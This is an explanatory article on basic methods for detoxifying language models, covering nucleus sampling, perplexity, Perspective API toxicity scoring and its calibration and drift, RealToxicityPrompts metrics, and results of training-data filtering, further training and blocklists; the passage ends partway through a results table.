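# Basic methods for detoxifying language models, and what they do to toxicity scores and to language-model quality

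## Language models, toxic text and three ways to reduce it

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train such models on enormous amounts of web text, which contains insults, slurs and threats, so the models sometimes write them too. Detoxification is the usual name for attempts to make this rarer by changing the training data, the way the model generates text, or the output that reaches the reader. Two early studies matter most for the basic methods. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a benchmark of about 100,000 half-sentences from the web for a model to continue. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, used that benchmark to test three fairly simple remedies and then examined their side effects.

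### Predicting and sampling text

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which only four tokens can follow "So long and thanks for": "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write text, a program repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all" here, the most likely next token is "the", with probability 0.77.

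The method for picking each token affects the quality of the text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. When they searched for the most probable continuation, they got the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they drew tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, they got cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor who talks about lunch. They attribute the second failure to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that hardly ever fit. Each has a tiny probability, but their combined probability is high enough that the program soon draws one. That token then becomes part of the context for everything after it.

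Their remedy, nucleus sampling, removes the tail of unlikely tokens. At each step the program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* = 0.9 and the four tokens above, "all" and "the" together reach only 0.77; adding "your" brings the total to 0.92, so the program discards "that". Dividing by 0.92 gives new probabilities of about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The set shrinks to one token where that token's probability alone reaches *p*, and can grow to about a thousand where many continuations are plausible.

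Gehman et al. and Welbl et al. both sampled with *p* = 0.9, so their toxicity figures describe what the models write under that setting. A slur in the discarded tail cannot appear at that step, even though the model gave it some probability. Sampling is still random, so the same prompt can yield a polite continuation on one run and an abusive one on the next. Researchers therefore generate many continuations for each prompt before judging how toxic a model is.

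### Loss per token and perplexity

To measure how well a model predicts, researchers take text that a person wrote and look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss per token is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

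Suppose the phrase continued "all the", and the model gave those two tokens probabilities of 0.44 and 0.77. The negative logarithms are 0.82 and 0.26. Their average, the loss, is 0.54, and the perplexity is $e^{0.54}$, or about 1.72. If a change to the model cuts the probability of "all" to 0.22, the loss rises to 0.89 and the perplexity to 2.43. Lower is better for both, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

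A model's perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens it is, in effect, choosing between. The unmodified model in Welbl and colleagues, with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), had a loss of 2.40 on web text held back from training, or a perplexity of about 11. A rise of only 0.1 in loss raises perplexity by about 11%, whatever the starting loss.

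Both figures depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that split it the same way. A model and its detoxified version meet this condition if they use the same tokenizer. Low perplexity on human writing is a good sign, but low perplexity on text the model generated itself may just mean that the model is repeating itself, as in the Mexican university example. Holtzman and colleagues argue that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, and no lower.

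### Toxic language in the training data

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the training text. If a web page contains an insult, the model lowers its loss by giving the next word of the insult a high probability, just as it would with the next word of a recipe. Welbl and colleagues point out that a model that minimises loss on a corpus containing toxic documents will, by design, learn some of the structure of toxic language.

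Some of the text used to train language models is toxic. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text, about eight million documents, by following links posted on the discussion site Reddit. Gehman and colleagues scored these documents with Perspective API, a free online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Although OpenAI had already blocked some offensive Reddit communities, 4.3% of the documents scored 0.5 or more. In an open replica of the corpus, the share was 2.1%. Welbl and colleagues found 0.6% in C4, a web corpus whose makers had removed text containing any of a list of profanities and slurs.

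These small shares amount to many documents because the corpora are large. By a rough calculation, 4.3% of GPT-2's training text is about 340,000 documents, and 0.6% of C4's 365 million documents is over two million. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents had also been linked on r/The_Donald, a quarantined Reddit community, and another 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. The percentages are a classifier's estimates and are subject to its errors.

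Gehman and colleagues also found direct evidence that the training data drives the behaviour. They trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents and, separately, on non-toxic ones, then had each version write without a prompt. Before the extra training, a batch of 25 texts had a 33% chance of containing at least one that scored as toxic. That chance rose to 93% after training on toxic documents and fell to 9% after training on non-toxic ones. The prompt matters too. Some harmless half-sentences drew highly toxic continuations from every model in the study, including some that ended with an opening quotation mark or the words "full of".

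GPT-2 and the DeepMind model were trained only to predict text. Today's assistants go through three further stages, which Jurafsky and Martin describe: training on instructions paired with good responses, training on preferences (people or another model pick the better of two responses), and training on problems with checkable answers. Without these stages, a model may continue a request instead of answering it. An early GPT model, told to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, wrote a similar instruction about the theory of gravity, because such lines often follow one another on the web. Preference training also gives developers a way to discourage abusive text that the early studies did not test, since it lowers the probability of responses that people rejected. The early results therefore apply to the kind of model an assistant is built on, and how far they carry over to the finished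 assistant has to be tested.

### What counts as toxic

Detoxification researchers took their definition of "toxic", which is narrower than the everyday one, from the classifier they relied on. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Welbl and colleagues adopted this definition so that they could compare their results with earlier ones, but warned that such judgements depend on the rater, the rater's culture and the context the rater imagines.

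The second half of the definition, that a toxic comment is likely to drive someone away, is questionable. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critique prompted by Jigsaw's decision to close the service at the end of 2026, cites an experiment in which people spent less time on social media once toxic posts no longer appeared in their feeds. Toxic comments apparently keep some readers around. The paper also points out that the annotators' instructions changed the definition's "and" to "or", so the label in practice covers comments that are either rude or likely to drive someone away, which is broader than the official wording.

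Toxicity in this sense overlaps with several other harms but is not identical to any of them. Hate speech, for example, targets people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion. Calling a stranger an idiot over a parking space is toxic but not hate speech. A calmly worded argument for stripping a religious minority of its rights might be hate speech without being toxic, though the DeepMind raters were unsure how to rate discriminatory political opinions.

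Stereotypes can be even harder to catch, because they may show up only across many texts. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he". That sentence wouldn't make anyone leave a discussion. But if a model wrote "he" every time over thousands of samples, it would have a bias that scoring each text separately couldn't reveal.

A language model could have a toxicity score of zero and still give harmful help or false information. The textbook's examples of responses that preference training should discourage include civil-toned advice on embezzlement that begins with fake expense reports. Welbl and colleagues also list wrong medical information and disinformation aimed at voters as harms outside the usual definitions of toxicity.

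Even inside the definition there are cases on which reasonable people split. The DeepMind team told its raters to judge only the machine's continuation, but to judge it in context. "In nice houses" is harmless by itself and toxic after "Poor people don't deserve to live". With "in squalor" instead, the sentence is fine. That rule settles some cases. Others stayed ambiguous, and the team listed them:

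- text that quotes toxic language, whether neutrally or in order to disagree with it
- sarcasm and satire
- rudeness towards a hateful group, such as Nazis
- reclaimed slurs, which members of a group may use among themselves, when the author is unknown or is a machine

One continuation in the study, apparently sarcastic, was a demand that the law cap the sentence for brutal rapes at 364 days, followed by a complaint that women had too little protection. It received three ratings of "not toxic", three of "unsure" and one of "very toxic". The researchers' own position on reclaimed slurs was that a language model cannot safely use them because it has no identity, though they acknowledged that this rule would be wrong for some applications.

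These cases matter for the remedies as much as for the ratings, because a filter that removes every quoted slur will also remove court reports, histories of racism and people's accounts of their own abuse. Whether removing these texts counts as a success depends on what the model is for.

### Where developers can intervene

Before training, developers can filter the training set by removing documents that a classifier scores as toxic. During generation, they can steer the model away from toxic text by changing its token probabilities or internal activations. After generation, they can filter the output by generating several continuations and returning one that a classifier scores as non-toxic. All three methods can be used together, as Welbl and colleagues did.

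Combinations of these methods brought automatic toxicity scores close to zero, and human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic. But filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text about or by marginalised groups. After strong intervention, the raters judged most of the continuations that still had high toxicity scores to be harmless.

A fall in the toxicity score doesn't by itself show whether the model has also become less useful. A program that answered every prompt with the same remark about the weather would get a nearly perfect score and be useless. A low score may come from a model that handles difficult subjects decently, or from one that has stopped writing about them. Loss on human-written text helps to tell these apart, because it rises when a model gets worse at predicting text about those subjects.

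Loss also needs careful interpretation, because part of any increase after detoxification is intended. A model that gives insults a low probability will predict abusive comments badly, as its developers wanted. Worse predictions of harmless text, such as an encyclopaedia article about an actress or a tweet in African-American English, are an unintended side effect.

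## How automatic toxicity scores are computed

Most toxicity figures in this literature come from running Perspective API over a model's continuations of the half-sentences in RealToxicityPrompts.

### Perspective API

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. It returns a toxicity score and separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. A request takes about a tenth of a second. Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data.

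The score comes from a neural network trained on human labels. Jigsaw gathered comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites and had crowdworkers judge them. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), which applied the API to tweets, between three and ten people labelled each comment, and a comment that six out of ten called toxic got a label of 0.6. The network learns to predict labels like these, so it can score text nobody has rated. Gehman and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.97 for the version they used, which means it has a 97% chance of scoring a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing.

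The API's only input is the text, so the same words get the same score regardless of who wrote them, whom they were aimed at or what came before. Hartmann and colleagues report that the API scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. A 20-token continuation fits well within that limit, but web pages are usually longer. If the limit already applied in 2020 and researchers submitted whole documents, their estimates of how much training text is toxic are based mostly on the beginnings of those documents.

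### RealToxicityPrompts

Toxic sentences are rare in ordinary web text, so a random sample would have given Gehman and colleagues few of them. Instead, they took sentences of 64 to 1,024 characters from the open replica of GPT-2's training corpus, scored each one with Perspective API, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale (below 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 or above). They then split each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and keeping the second as a record of what a person had written next. After they removed non-English text and very long prompts, 99,016 prompts remained, averaging about 12 tokens.

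RealToxicityPrompts split each sentence in half, scored the halves separately, and labeled the first half, called the prompt, toxic if it scored at least 0.5. This gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. Half of the full sentences had scored at least 0.5, but only 22% of the prompts did, because the toxic wording is usually in one half of the sentence.

By subtraction, at least 27,000 of the "non-toxic" prompts, or about 35%, come from the start of sentences that scored as toxic when complete. Many of them lead up to an insult that the researchers cut off. A model that continues such a prompt with abuse may be making a good prediction of what the writer was about to say. The benchmark is a stress test, and its figures don't measure how often ordinary users would encounter abuse.

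### The two metrics

For each prompt, the model writes *k* continuations, usually 25, of up to 20 tokens each. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation *j* of prompt *i*, and there are *N* prompts, then:

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j}\, s_{ij}\ge 0.5\right]$$

The bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose two prompts have three continuations each. The first prompt's continuations score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, and the second's score 0.05, 0.30 and 0.45. The maxima are 0.70 and 0.45, so the expected maximum toxicity is their mean, 0.575. One of the two maxima reaches the 0.5 threshold, so the toxicity probability is 1/2.

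Both metrics depend only on each prompt's worst continuation. A prompt that yields one insult and 24 polite sentences adds as much to the toxicity probability as a prompt that yields 25 insults. This suits a developer worried about the worst thing a model might write, but it gives little idea of how often the model writes such things. A third metric, the toxic fraction, is the share of all continuations that count as toxic. In the earlier example, it is one in six.

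These are the published baselines, all with 25 continuations per prompt. The last row is the unmodified DeepMind model from Welbl and colleagues.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
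| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, set to write like Wikipedia | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| DeepMind, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.44 |

GPT-2 produced at least one continuation that scored as toxic for almost half of the non-toxic prompts. Size made little difference. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the version of GPT-2 in the table, but its figures are nearly the same. CTRL, a 2019 model that takes a code for the kind of text it should produce, scored 0.44 even when the code was for Wikipedia.

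### How the number of continuations changes the result

A toxicity probability of 0.44 sounds as if the model is toxic nearly half the time. It usually isn't. If each continuation has the same chance *q* of being toxic, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* continuations is toxic is

$$P_n = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

With *q* = 2.3%, the score is 0.44 for 25 continuations per prompt, 0.21 for ten and 0.11 for five. Because *q* differs between prompts, 2.3% is the lowest average rate that could produce 0.44 with 25 continuations. At the other extreme, a model that was always toxic after 44% of the prompts and never toxic after the rest would score 0.44 with any number of continuations.

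Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of texts sampled. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Two figures are comparable only if researchers sampled the same number of texts for each, and in one prominent case they did not.

Gehman and colleagues compared several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activations during generation, had the lowest toxicity scores. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2, so the researchers generated only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM and 25 with everything else. They describe no correction for this difference, and the caption to their results lists 25 for all methods.

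The formula above can roughly convert figures for 10 continuations into figures for 25. If *q* were the same for every prompt, then $P_{25} = 1-(1-P_{10})^{2.5}$, and PPLM's published 0.49 and 0.17 would become 0.81 and 0.37. Variation in *q* between prompts would make the increase smaller, but extra continuations can't lower the figures, so the values for 25 continuations should lie between the published numbers and the converted ones.

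| Method applied to GPT-2 | Continuations per prompt | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Blocking a list of swear words and slurs | 25 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 25 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| PPLM, as published | 10 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| PPLM, estimated range | 25 | 0.49 to 0.81 | 0.17 to 0.37 |

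The score for further training on non-toxic text falls inside PPLM's range in both columns, so the published figures don't establish which method works better. At the top of its range, PPLM would do no better after toxic prompts than a list of banned words. PPLM also has a lower expected maximum toxicity (0.52 against 0.57 after toxic prompts, 0.32 against 0.37 after the others), but that lead is uncertain for the same reason.

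PPLM also ran on a larger GPT-2 than the other methods did, which probably mattered little, since the unmodified large and small models scored about the same. It picked each token from the ten most probable ones, whereas the other methods used nucleus sampling. Limiting the choice to ten tokens may have removed some toxic words by itself.

Welbl and colleagues later chose PPLM for their study because it had been the strongest method that acts during generation. On their model, with 25 continuations by their account, it lowered the toxicity probability from 0.87 to 0.76 after toxic prompts and from 0.44 to 0.25 after non-toxic ones. The drop after toxic prompts was much smaller than in the 2020 results. The comparison is only suggestive because the model and settings were different, but counting 10 continuations as 25 would produce this sort of gap.

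HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a large benchmark that includes RealToxicityPrompts, also samples continuations differently. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that HELM draws five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. It also uses the API's score for the first section of a text, whereas Gehman and colleagues used the score for the whole text. HELM's scores therefore can't be compared with those from the original protocol, even though both have the same name.

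### Short fragments and unfamiliar text

Welbl and colleagues found two problems with the 20-token limit. Twenty tokens are sometimes too few for anyone to tell whether a text is toxic. The limit can also cut off a continuation in the middle of a word. For example, "assessment" may be cut to "ass", which can be enough to trigger the classifier.

They reran the evaluation with longer continuations and removed the incomplete sentence at the end of each. The overall pattern stayed the same, so short length and incomplete endings don't explain the main results, though they can affect individual scores. The classifier tended to agree more with human raters on longer texts.

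The classifier may also be less accurate on machine text, because Jigsaw built it for comments that people post in discussions, while a language model produces fragments of news stories, recipes, film dialogue and much else. In a small check by Gehman and colleagues, three of the researchers judged 100 documents from the web corpus and 100 texts by GPT-2. Their judgements agreed with the API on 88% of the human documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts, and the correlations with its scores were 0.83 and 0.65 respectively. The samples are small, but one would expect lower agreement when a classifier is used outside its domain.

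### Whether the score is a probability

A toxicity score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of toxic texts, so that 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. Gehman and colleagues treated Perspective's scores as calibrated because Jigsaw had adjusted them with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from the classifier's raw output to the share of toxic texts in a labelled sample. Welbl and colleagues also call the scores calibrated, and they take a score of 0.7 rather than 0.5 to mean that the classifier is more certain the text is toxic, not that the text is more severe.

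Official descriptions of the score vary. Conversation AI, the research initiative behind the API, described an early version as scoring a text by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Later documentation, which a user quoted in a GitHub question, explains a score of 0.8 as meaning that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject both the frequency reading and the eight-out-of-ten reading. According to technical documentation from 2017 that they cite, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, a balance that no real forum or web corpus has.

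These accounts are compatible, because a score can be an accurate probability on a dataset that is half toxic and badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose Jigsaw's sample holds 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless comments, and 70 of the toxic ones and 30 of the harmless ones get about the same raw output. Calibration gives those 100 comments a score of 0.7, since 70 of them are toxic. Now suppose a forum has the same 1,000 toxic comments but 19,000 harmless ones. If the classifier behaves as before, 70 toxic and 570 harmless comments will score 0.7, so only 11% of the comments with that score are toxic. As toxic text becomes rarer, a larger share of high scores are false alarms. This matters a lot for detoxified models because they produce less toxic text.

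Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested Perspective's scores directly against human judgments. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election and picked 1,000 of them, 50 from each of 20 equal bands of Perspective's scale. They gave these to five trained annotators who didn't know the scores. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being judged toxic by a majority of the annotators.

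The base rate is probably only part of the explanation. How strict the annotators were also matters, since they had only Jigsaw's one-sentence definition to go on and the number of tweets they called toxic ranged from 12 to 103. But all five gave probabilities well below the classifier's scores. Vidgen and colleagues thought Jigsaw's own calibration was meant only to keep 0.8 usable as a cutoff for moderators whenever the model changed.

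In the same test, the classifier ranked tweets well, with an AUC of 0.899, meaning that a toxic tweet scored higher than a harmless one about nine times out of ten. This suggests that when two models are tested with the same classifier and protocol, a clearly higher toxicity probability is decent evidence that a model writes more toxic text. The absolute values are much less informative. An expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance of toxicity or measure how severe the toxicity is, and a text that just reaches 0.5 may well be harmless.

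Researchers choose the cutoff, and their choice can change a result a lot when the counts are small. One candidate in the election data, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7.

### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time and didn't announce every change. Users couldn't ask for an older version. The same sentence could therefore get quite different scores in 2020 and 2023, with nothing in the output to show that the model had changed.

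Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report this as a 49% reduction, but their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The four toxicity ranges had originally held 25,000 full sentences each. After rescoring, the highest range held 5,228 and the lowest held 48,600.

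Many of the changes in score between 2020 and 2023 look like corrections. The opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the opening of a definition of arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. A phrase about "consummate bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. The newer classifier was probably better, at least on examples like these. Some of the "toxic prompts" used for the 2020 baselines were therefore harmless text.

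Although the new classifier was better, its results could not be compared with older ones. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs from HELM, which was then about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for only 13 of the 37 models, but 24 changed rank. Most of these moved by a few places, and the least toxic models hardly moved. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th to 23rd, because its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

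UDDIA, a method published only a few months earlier, is the more worrying case for detoxification research. Its published expected maximum toxicity was 33.2%, but the newer classifier scored the same continuations at 23.6%, almost ten points lower. For comparison, further training on non-toxic text had lowered GPT-2's expected maximum by 14 points after non-toxic prompts. Anyone who scores a new method today and copies the older methods' scores from their papers may credit the new method with an improvement that came from Jigsaw's change to the classifier.

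The scores also shifted by different amounts. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA did worse after rescoring and further training on non-toxic text did better. Many studies rescore only the continuations and keep the 2020 labels for the prompts, but Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than scoring both with the same version. This is probably because the prompts labelled toxic in 2020 include some, like the one about arthropods, that are unlikely to lead a model to produce abusive text.

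Welbl and colleagues' main comparison has some of these problems. They reported that their strongest combination of remedies reduced toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts 17-fold compared with the best earlier result, PPLM's 0.17, which they copied from the 2020 paper. The true reduction may be larger, because the PPLM figure is based on 10 draws, or smaller, because the figure may also come from an older version of the classifier. Their comparisons between their own models are more reliable, provided they scored all of them at around the same time.

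### The closure and the alternatives

Perspective API will stop working after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It offers no help with migration. After that date, nobody will be able to use the classifier behind most of the results in this field to score a new model's continuations or recheck old scores.

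Some of the API's scores will remain available. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through the API and released the results for 5.9 million pieces of text. The archive gives six attribute scores and the query time for each text, but users have to fetch the texts from the original datasets. It includes about 198,000 records from RealToxicityPrompts. Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges* holds the 2023 rescoring of the same benchmark, along with rescored outputs from HELM and from several detoxification methods. With the original 2020 release, researchers have three sets of scores for the benchmark and can still study how the classifier drifted.

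None of the replacements is equivalent. Hartmann and colleagues name Detoxify as the most widely used open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so it reflects much of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. They warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Anyone can download the model and keep a copy, so scores from a particular version at least remain reproducible. The same is true of open multilingual classifiers such as the one from textdetox, a group that works on rewriting toxic text in more than a dozen languages.

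OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen categories. Its model name always points to the latest version, so the service could change without notice, as Perspective did. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that classify text according to a written policy, which lets researchers state exactly what they mean by toxic. But two studies that use the same model with different policies are measuring different things, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that researchers track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its model versions. They recommend human labels where possible, or else open classifiers that researchers have calibrated and whose version they report.

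A score of 0.5 from any of these tools does not necessarily indicate the same toxicity as a 0.5 from Perspective, so researchers can't directly compare a new model's scores from them with GPT-2's 0.48. But Gehman and colleagues released the continuations behind their figures, so a researcher who switches to another classifier can score those too and get a new baseline for GPT-2.

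## Filtering the training data and the output

Welbl and colleagues tested training-set filtering and output filtering, separately and together, on models of the same size and design, so their results are the easiest to compare.

### Removing documents before training

Most earlier attempts at detoxification started from a model already trained on toxic text. Welbl and colleagues tested the effect of showing a model as little of that text as possible from the start. They scored the 365 million documents in C4 for toxicity with Perspective API and made three smaller corpora by dropping every document that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They trained a new model from scratch on each corpus, with the same design and number of training steps as the unfiltered model.

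| Documents removed | Documents left | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 365 million (100%) | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Score above 0.2 | 311 million (85%) | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Score above 0.1 | 209 million (57%) | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Score above 0.05 | 78 million (22%) | 0.41 | 0.17 |

The filters work, but they remove far more text than the toxicity figures for C4 would suggest. The strictest filter discards about 287 million documents, or 78% of the corpus, although only 0.6% of documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity. It discards roughly 130 documents for every one that scores as toxic, and even the loosest filter discards about 25.

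These thresholds are much lower than the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues describe as advisable for moderating comments. They point out that such low thresholds also remove documents whose classification is uncertain, and that Jigsaw focused on higher scores when it worked to reduce the classifier's biases. About 131 million documents score between 0.05 and 0.1. Even if the scores were accurate probabilities, fewer than one in ten of those documents would be toxic. The true share is probably much lower, because the scores tend to overstate toxicity in a corpus where it is rare.

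Removing those 131 million documents still lowered the toxicity probability after toxic prompts from 0.56 to 0.41, but the experiment doesn't show why. Some long documents may contain a single abusive passage that barely affects the score or comes after the part the classifier scored. Others may be civil discussions of subjects that often attract abuse, such as crime or immigration, and a model that has read less about these subjects may be less likely to bring them up when it continues a prompt. If the second explanation is right, part of the improvement comes from the model knowing less about those subjects.

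The results are also a little noisy. When the models wrote without a prompt, the toxicity probability was 0.16 for the unfiltered model and 0.09, 0.11 and 0.04 for the filtered ones, from the loosest filter to the strictest. The middle filter did slightly worse than the loosest, but with only one model per threshold, a difference of a few hundredths could be chance.

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API both to filter the training documents and to score the results. They chose it for filtering because it was the closest match to the automatic evaluation, which makes the method look as good as it can on that evaluation. If Perspective API wrongly gives high scores to some kinds of harmless text, the filter removes that text from training, the model writes less of it, and the toxicity score falls without any reduction in toxicity.

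The model trained with the strictest filter still had a toxicity probability of 0.41 after toxic prompts, although no document in its training corpus had scored above 0.05. A model can pick up a hostile tone from the prompt and continue it in ordinary words. Some of the remaining high scores are also false positives. Stricter filtering increased the loss on ordinary text.

### Further training on non-toxic text

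Training a new model is expensive, and most people who want a less toxic model already have a model to start from. Gehman and colleagues took the cheaper approach of continuing ordinary training of GPT-2 on low-toxicity documents. They ranked the documents in the open replica of its training corpus by toxicity score and trained the model for three passes on the lowest 2%, about 150,000 documents with scores of about 0.03 or less. None of the benchmark's prompts came from these documents.

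The resulting toxicity probabilities, 0.59 after toxic prompts and 0.23 after non-toxic ones, fall between those of the two looser training-set filters in the DeepMind study, even though GPT-2 had already learned from toxic text and the extra training used a tiny fraction of the documents. The models and corpora were different, so this doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, but it suggests that a developer can get much of the benefit of moderate filtering without training a new model from scratch. GPT-2's predictions also seemed to get only slightly worse, with perplexity on web text rising from 18.04 to 18.57.

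Gehman and colleagues doubted that a model could ever fully forget toxic text in this way. They suggested that the model might have memorised some of the text, or that toxic examples might be unusually memorable and therefore harder to unlearn. Their results are consistent with this doubt, since the retrained model still produced at least one toxic continuation for most toxic prompts. For 327 prompts, every model in the study, including the detoxified versions, produced a continuation with a toxicity score of at least 0.9.

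A variant of this method keeps toxic text in the extra training but labels it. Each document in a random sample began with a marker that identified it as toxic or non-toxic. During generation, the non-toxic marker was placed before the prompt to steer the model toward non-toxic text. This hardly helped. The toxicity probabilities were 0.84 and 0.44, against 0.88 and 0.48 for plain GPT-2. Twenty tokens of a hostile sentence probably influence the continuation more than a label that appeared only during a short period of extra training.

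### Word blocklists

A blocklist prevents the model from writing certain words. Gehman and colleagues used a public list of profanities and slurs. Because a word may consist of several tokens, their program stored each banned word as a sequence of tokens and set the next token's probability to zero whenever that token would complete one of the sequences.

The small effect on GPT-2 (0.81 instead of 0.88 after toxic prompts) is unsurprising because much abuse contains no banned words. For example, no sensible list would ban any of the words in "People like you should be locked up". A model that can't finish an insult with a slur can often use "idiot" or "trash" instead.

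The same list has more effect when it is used to filter training data. The C4 dataset leaves out every document that contained a listed word, which removes the hostile sentences around the word along with the word itself. In a later test of this method, the toxicity probability fell from 0.85 to 0.75 after toxic prompts and from 0.42 to 0.32 after non-toxic ones. The greater effect came with a much greater loss of text, since the filter removed 21% of the data.

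### Toxicity detection and question answering

That test was part of *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a large study of how the choice of training data affects a model. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources or filtering of the data. They trained some on a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, and others on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of 22 sources that include web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code.

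For the toxicity experiments, they filtered both corpora with Perspective API at five thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. As a control, they also built an inverse filter, which removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores. If ordinary filtering makes a model worse only because it leaves less text to learn from, then removing the least toxic text should hurt the model too.

They then ran three kinds of tests:

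- Toxic generation: each model wrote 25 continuations for every prompt from RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers sampled from the 40 most probable tokens instead of using nucleus sampling.
- Toxicity detection: they trained each finished model further to recognise offensive or hateful text in labelled examples, and averaged its performance over four test sets.
- Question answering: they trained the models further to answer questions and tested them on about thirty datasets, covering subjects from Wikipedia facts to biomedicine and common sense.

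The results for C4 are below. The last two columns give the average percentage change from the unfiltered model.

| Filter on C4 | Data left | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 0.81 | 0.40 | −0.9% | −0.7% |
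| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.35 | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 0.65 | 0.30 | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 0.55 | 0.20 | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Word list | 79% | 0.75 | 0.32 | −1.8% | – |
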